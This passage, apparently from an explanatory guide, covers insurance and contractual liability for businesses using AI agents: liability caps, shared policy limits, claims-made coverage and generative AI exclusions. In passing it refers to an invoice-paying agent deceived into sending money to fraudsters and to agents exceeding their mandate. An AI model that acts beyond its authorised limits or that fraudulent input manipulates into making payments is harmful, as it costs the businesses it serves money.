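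Liability insurance generally pays what the insured company legally owes to others. If the provider's contract caps its liability to the client at $120,000, the insurer has no reason to pay the client more, even under a $10 million policy. If the contract makes the client responsible for everything the agent does, the insurer may owe the client nothing. Liability insurance can help when the provider couldn't otherwise afford to pay what it owes, but it doesn't add to what the provider has agreed to cover. A client that wants more needs a higher cap in the contract, or a policy that pays the client directly when the agent exceeds its mandate.

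The policy limit may also be shared across all of a provider's agents. ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million agents, so a hypothetical $50 million limit would come to less than $17 per agent. Normally only a few agents would cause claims in any year, so a shared limit matters mainly if one flaw affects many agents at once.

A client can ask the provider for a certificate of insurance, which shows the insurer, the dates and the limits. The certificate usually leaves out the exclusions, so the client can ask for those too. The dates matter because many liability policies for technology companies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the client discovers a wrong payment a year after it was made and the policy has lapsed, the claim may not be covered.

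The client's own insurance may have gaps too. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms that many US insurers use, has published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions may matter less for the invoice agent, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, not payments to fraudsters. A crime or cyber policy is more likely to cover such a payment. But a policy written for employees who are tricked into sending money might not cover software deceived in the same way, and it may have its own AI exclusion. The client can describe the three-night fraud to its insurer and ask it to confirm in writing whether the policy would pay.
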